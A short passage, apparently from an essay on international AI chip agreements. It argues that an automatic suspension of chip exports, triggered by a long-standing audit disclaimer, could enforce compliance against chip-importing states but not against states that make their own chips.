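Financial auditors can't compel anyone either. Their opinions matter because lenders, investors and regulators act on them. A chip agreement could get a similar effect by fixing the response in advance. For example, a disclaimer that lasts more than 90 days could suspend chip exports to the declarant, without a new vote that a powerful ally could block. This would hurt a state that imports its chips, since newer models would soon make its existing chips outdated. A state that makes its own chips could ignore the suspension. The other parties' main remaining threat against such a state is to abandon their own limits, and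 they would be reluctant to do that unless the violation was large and well documented.
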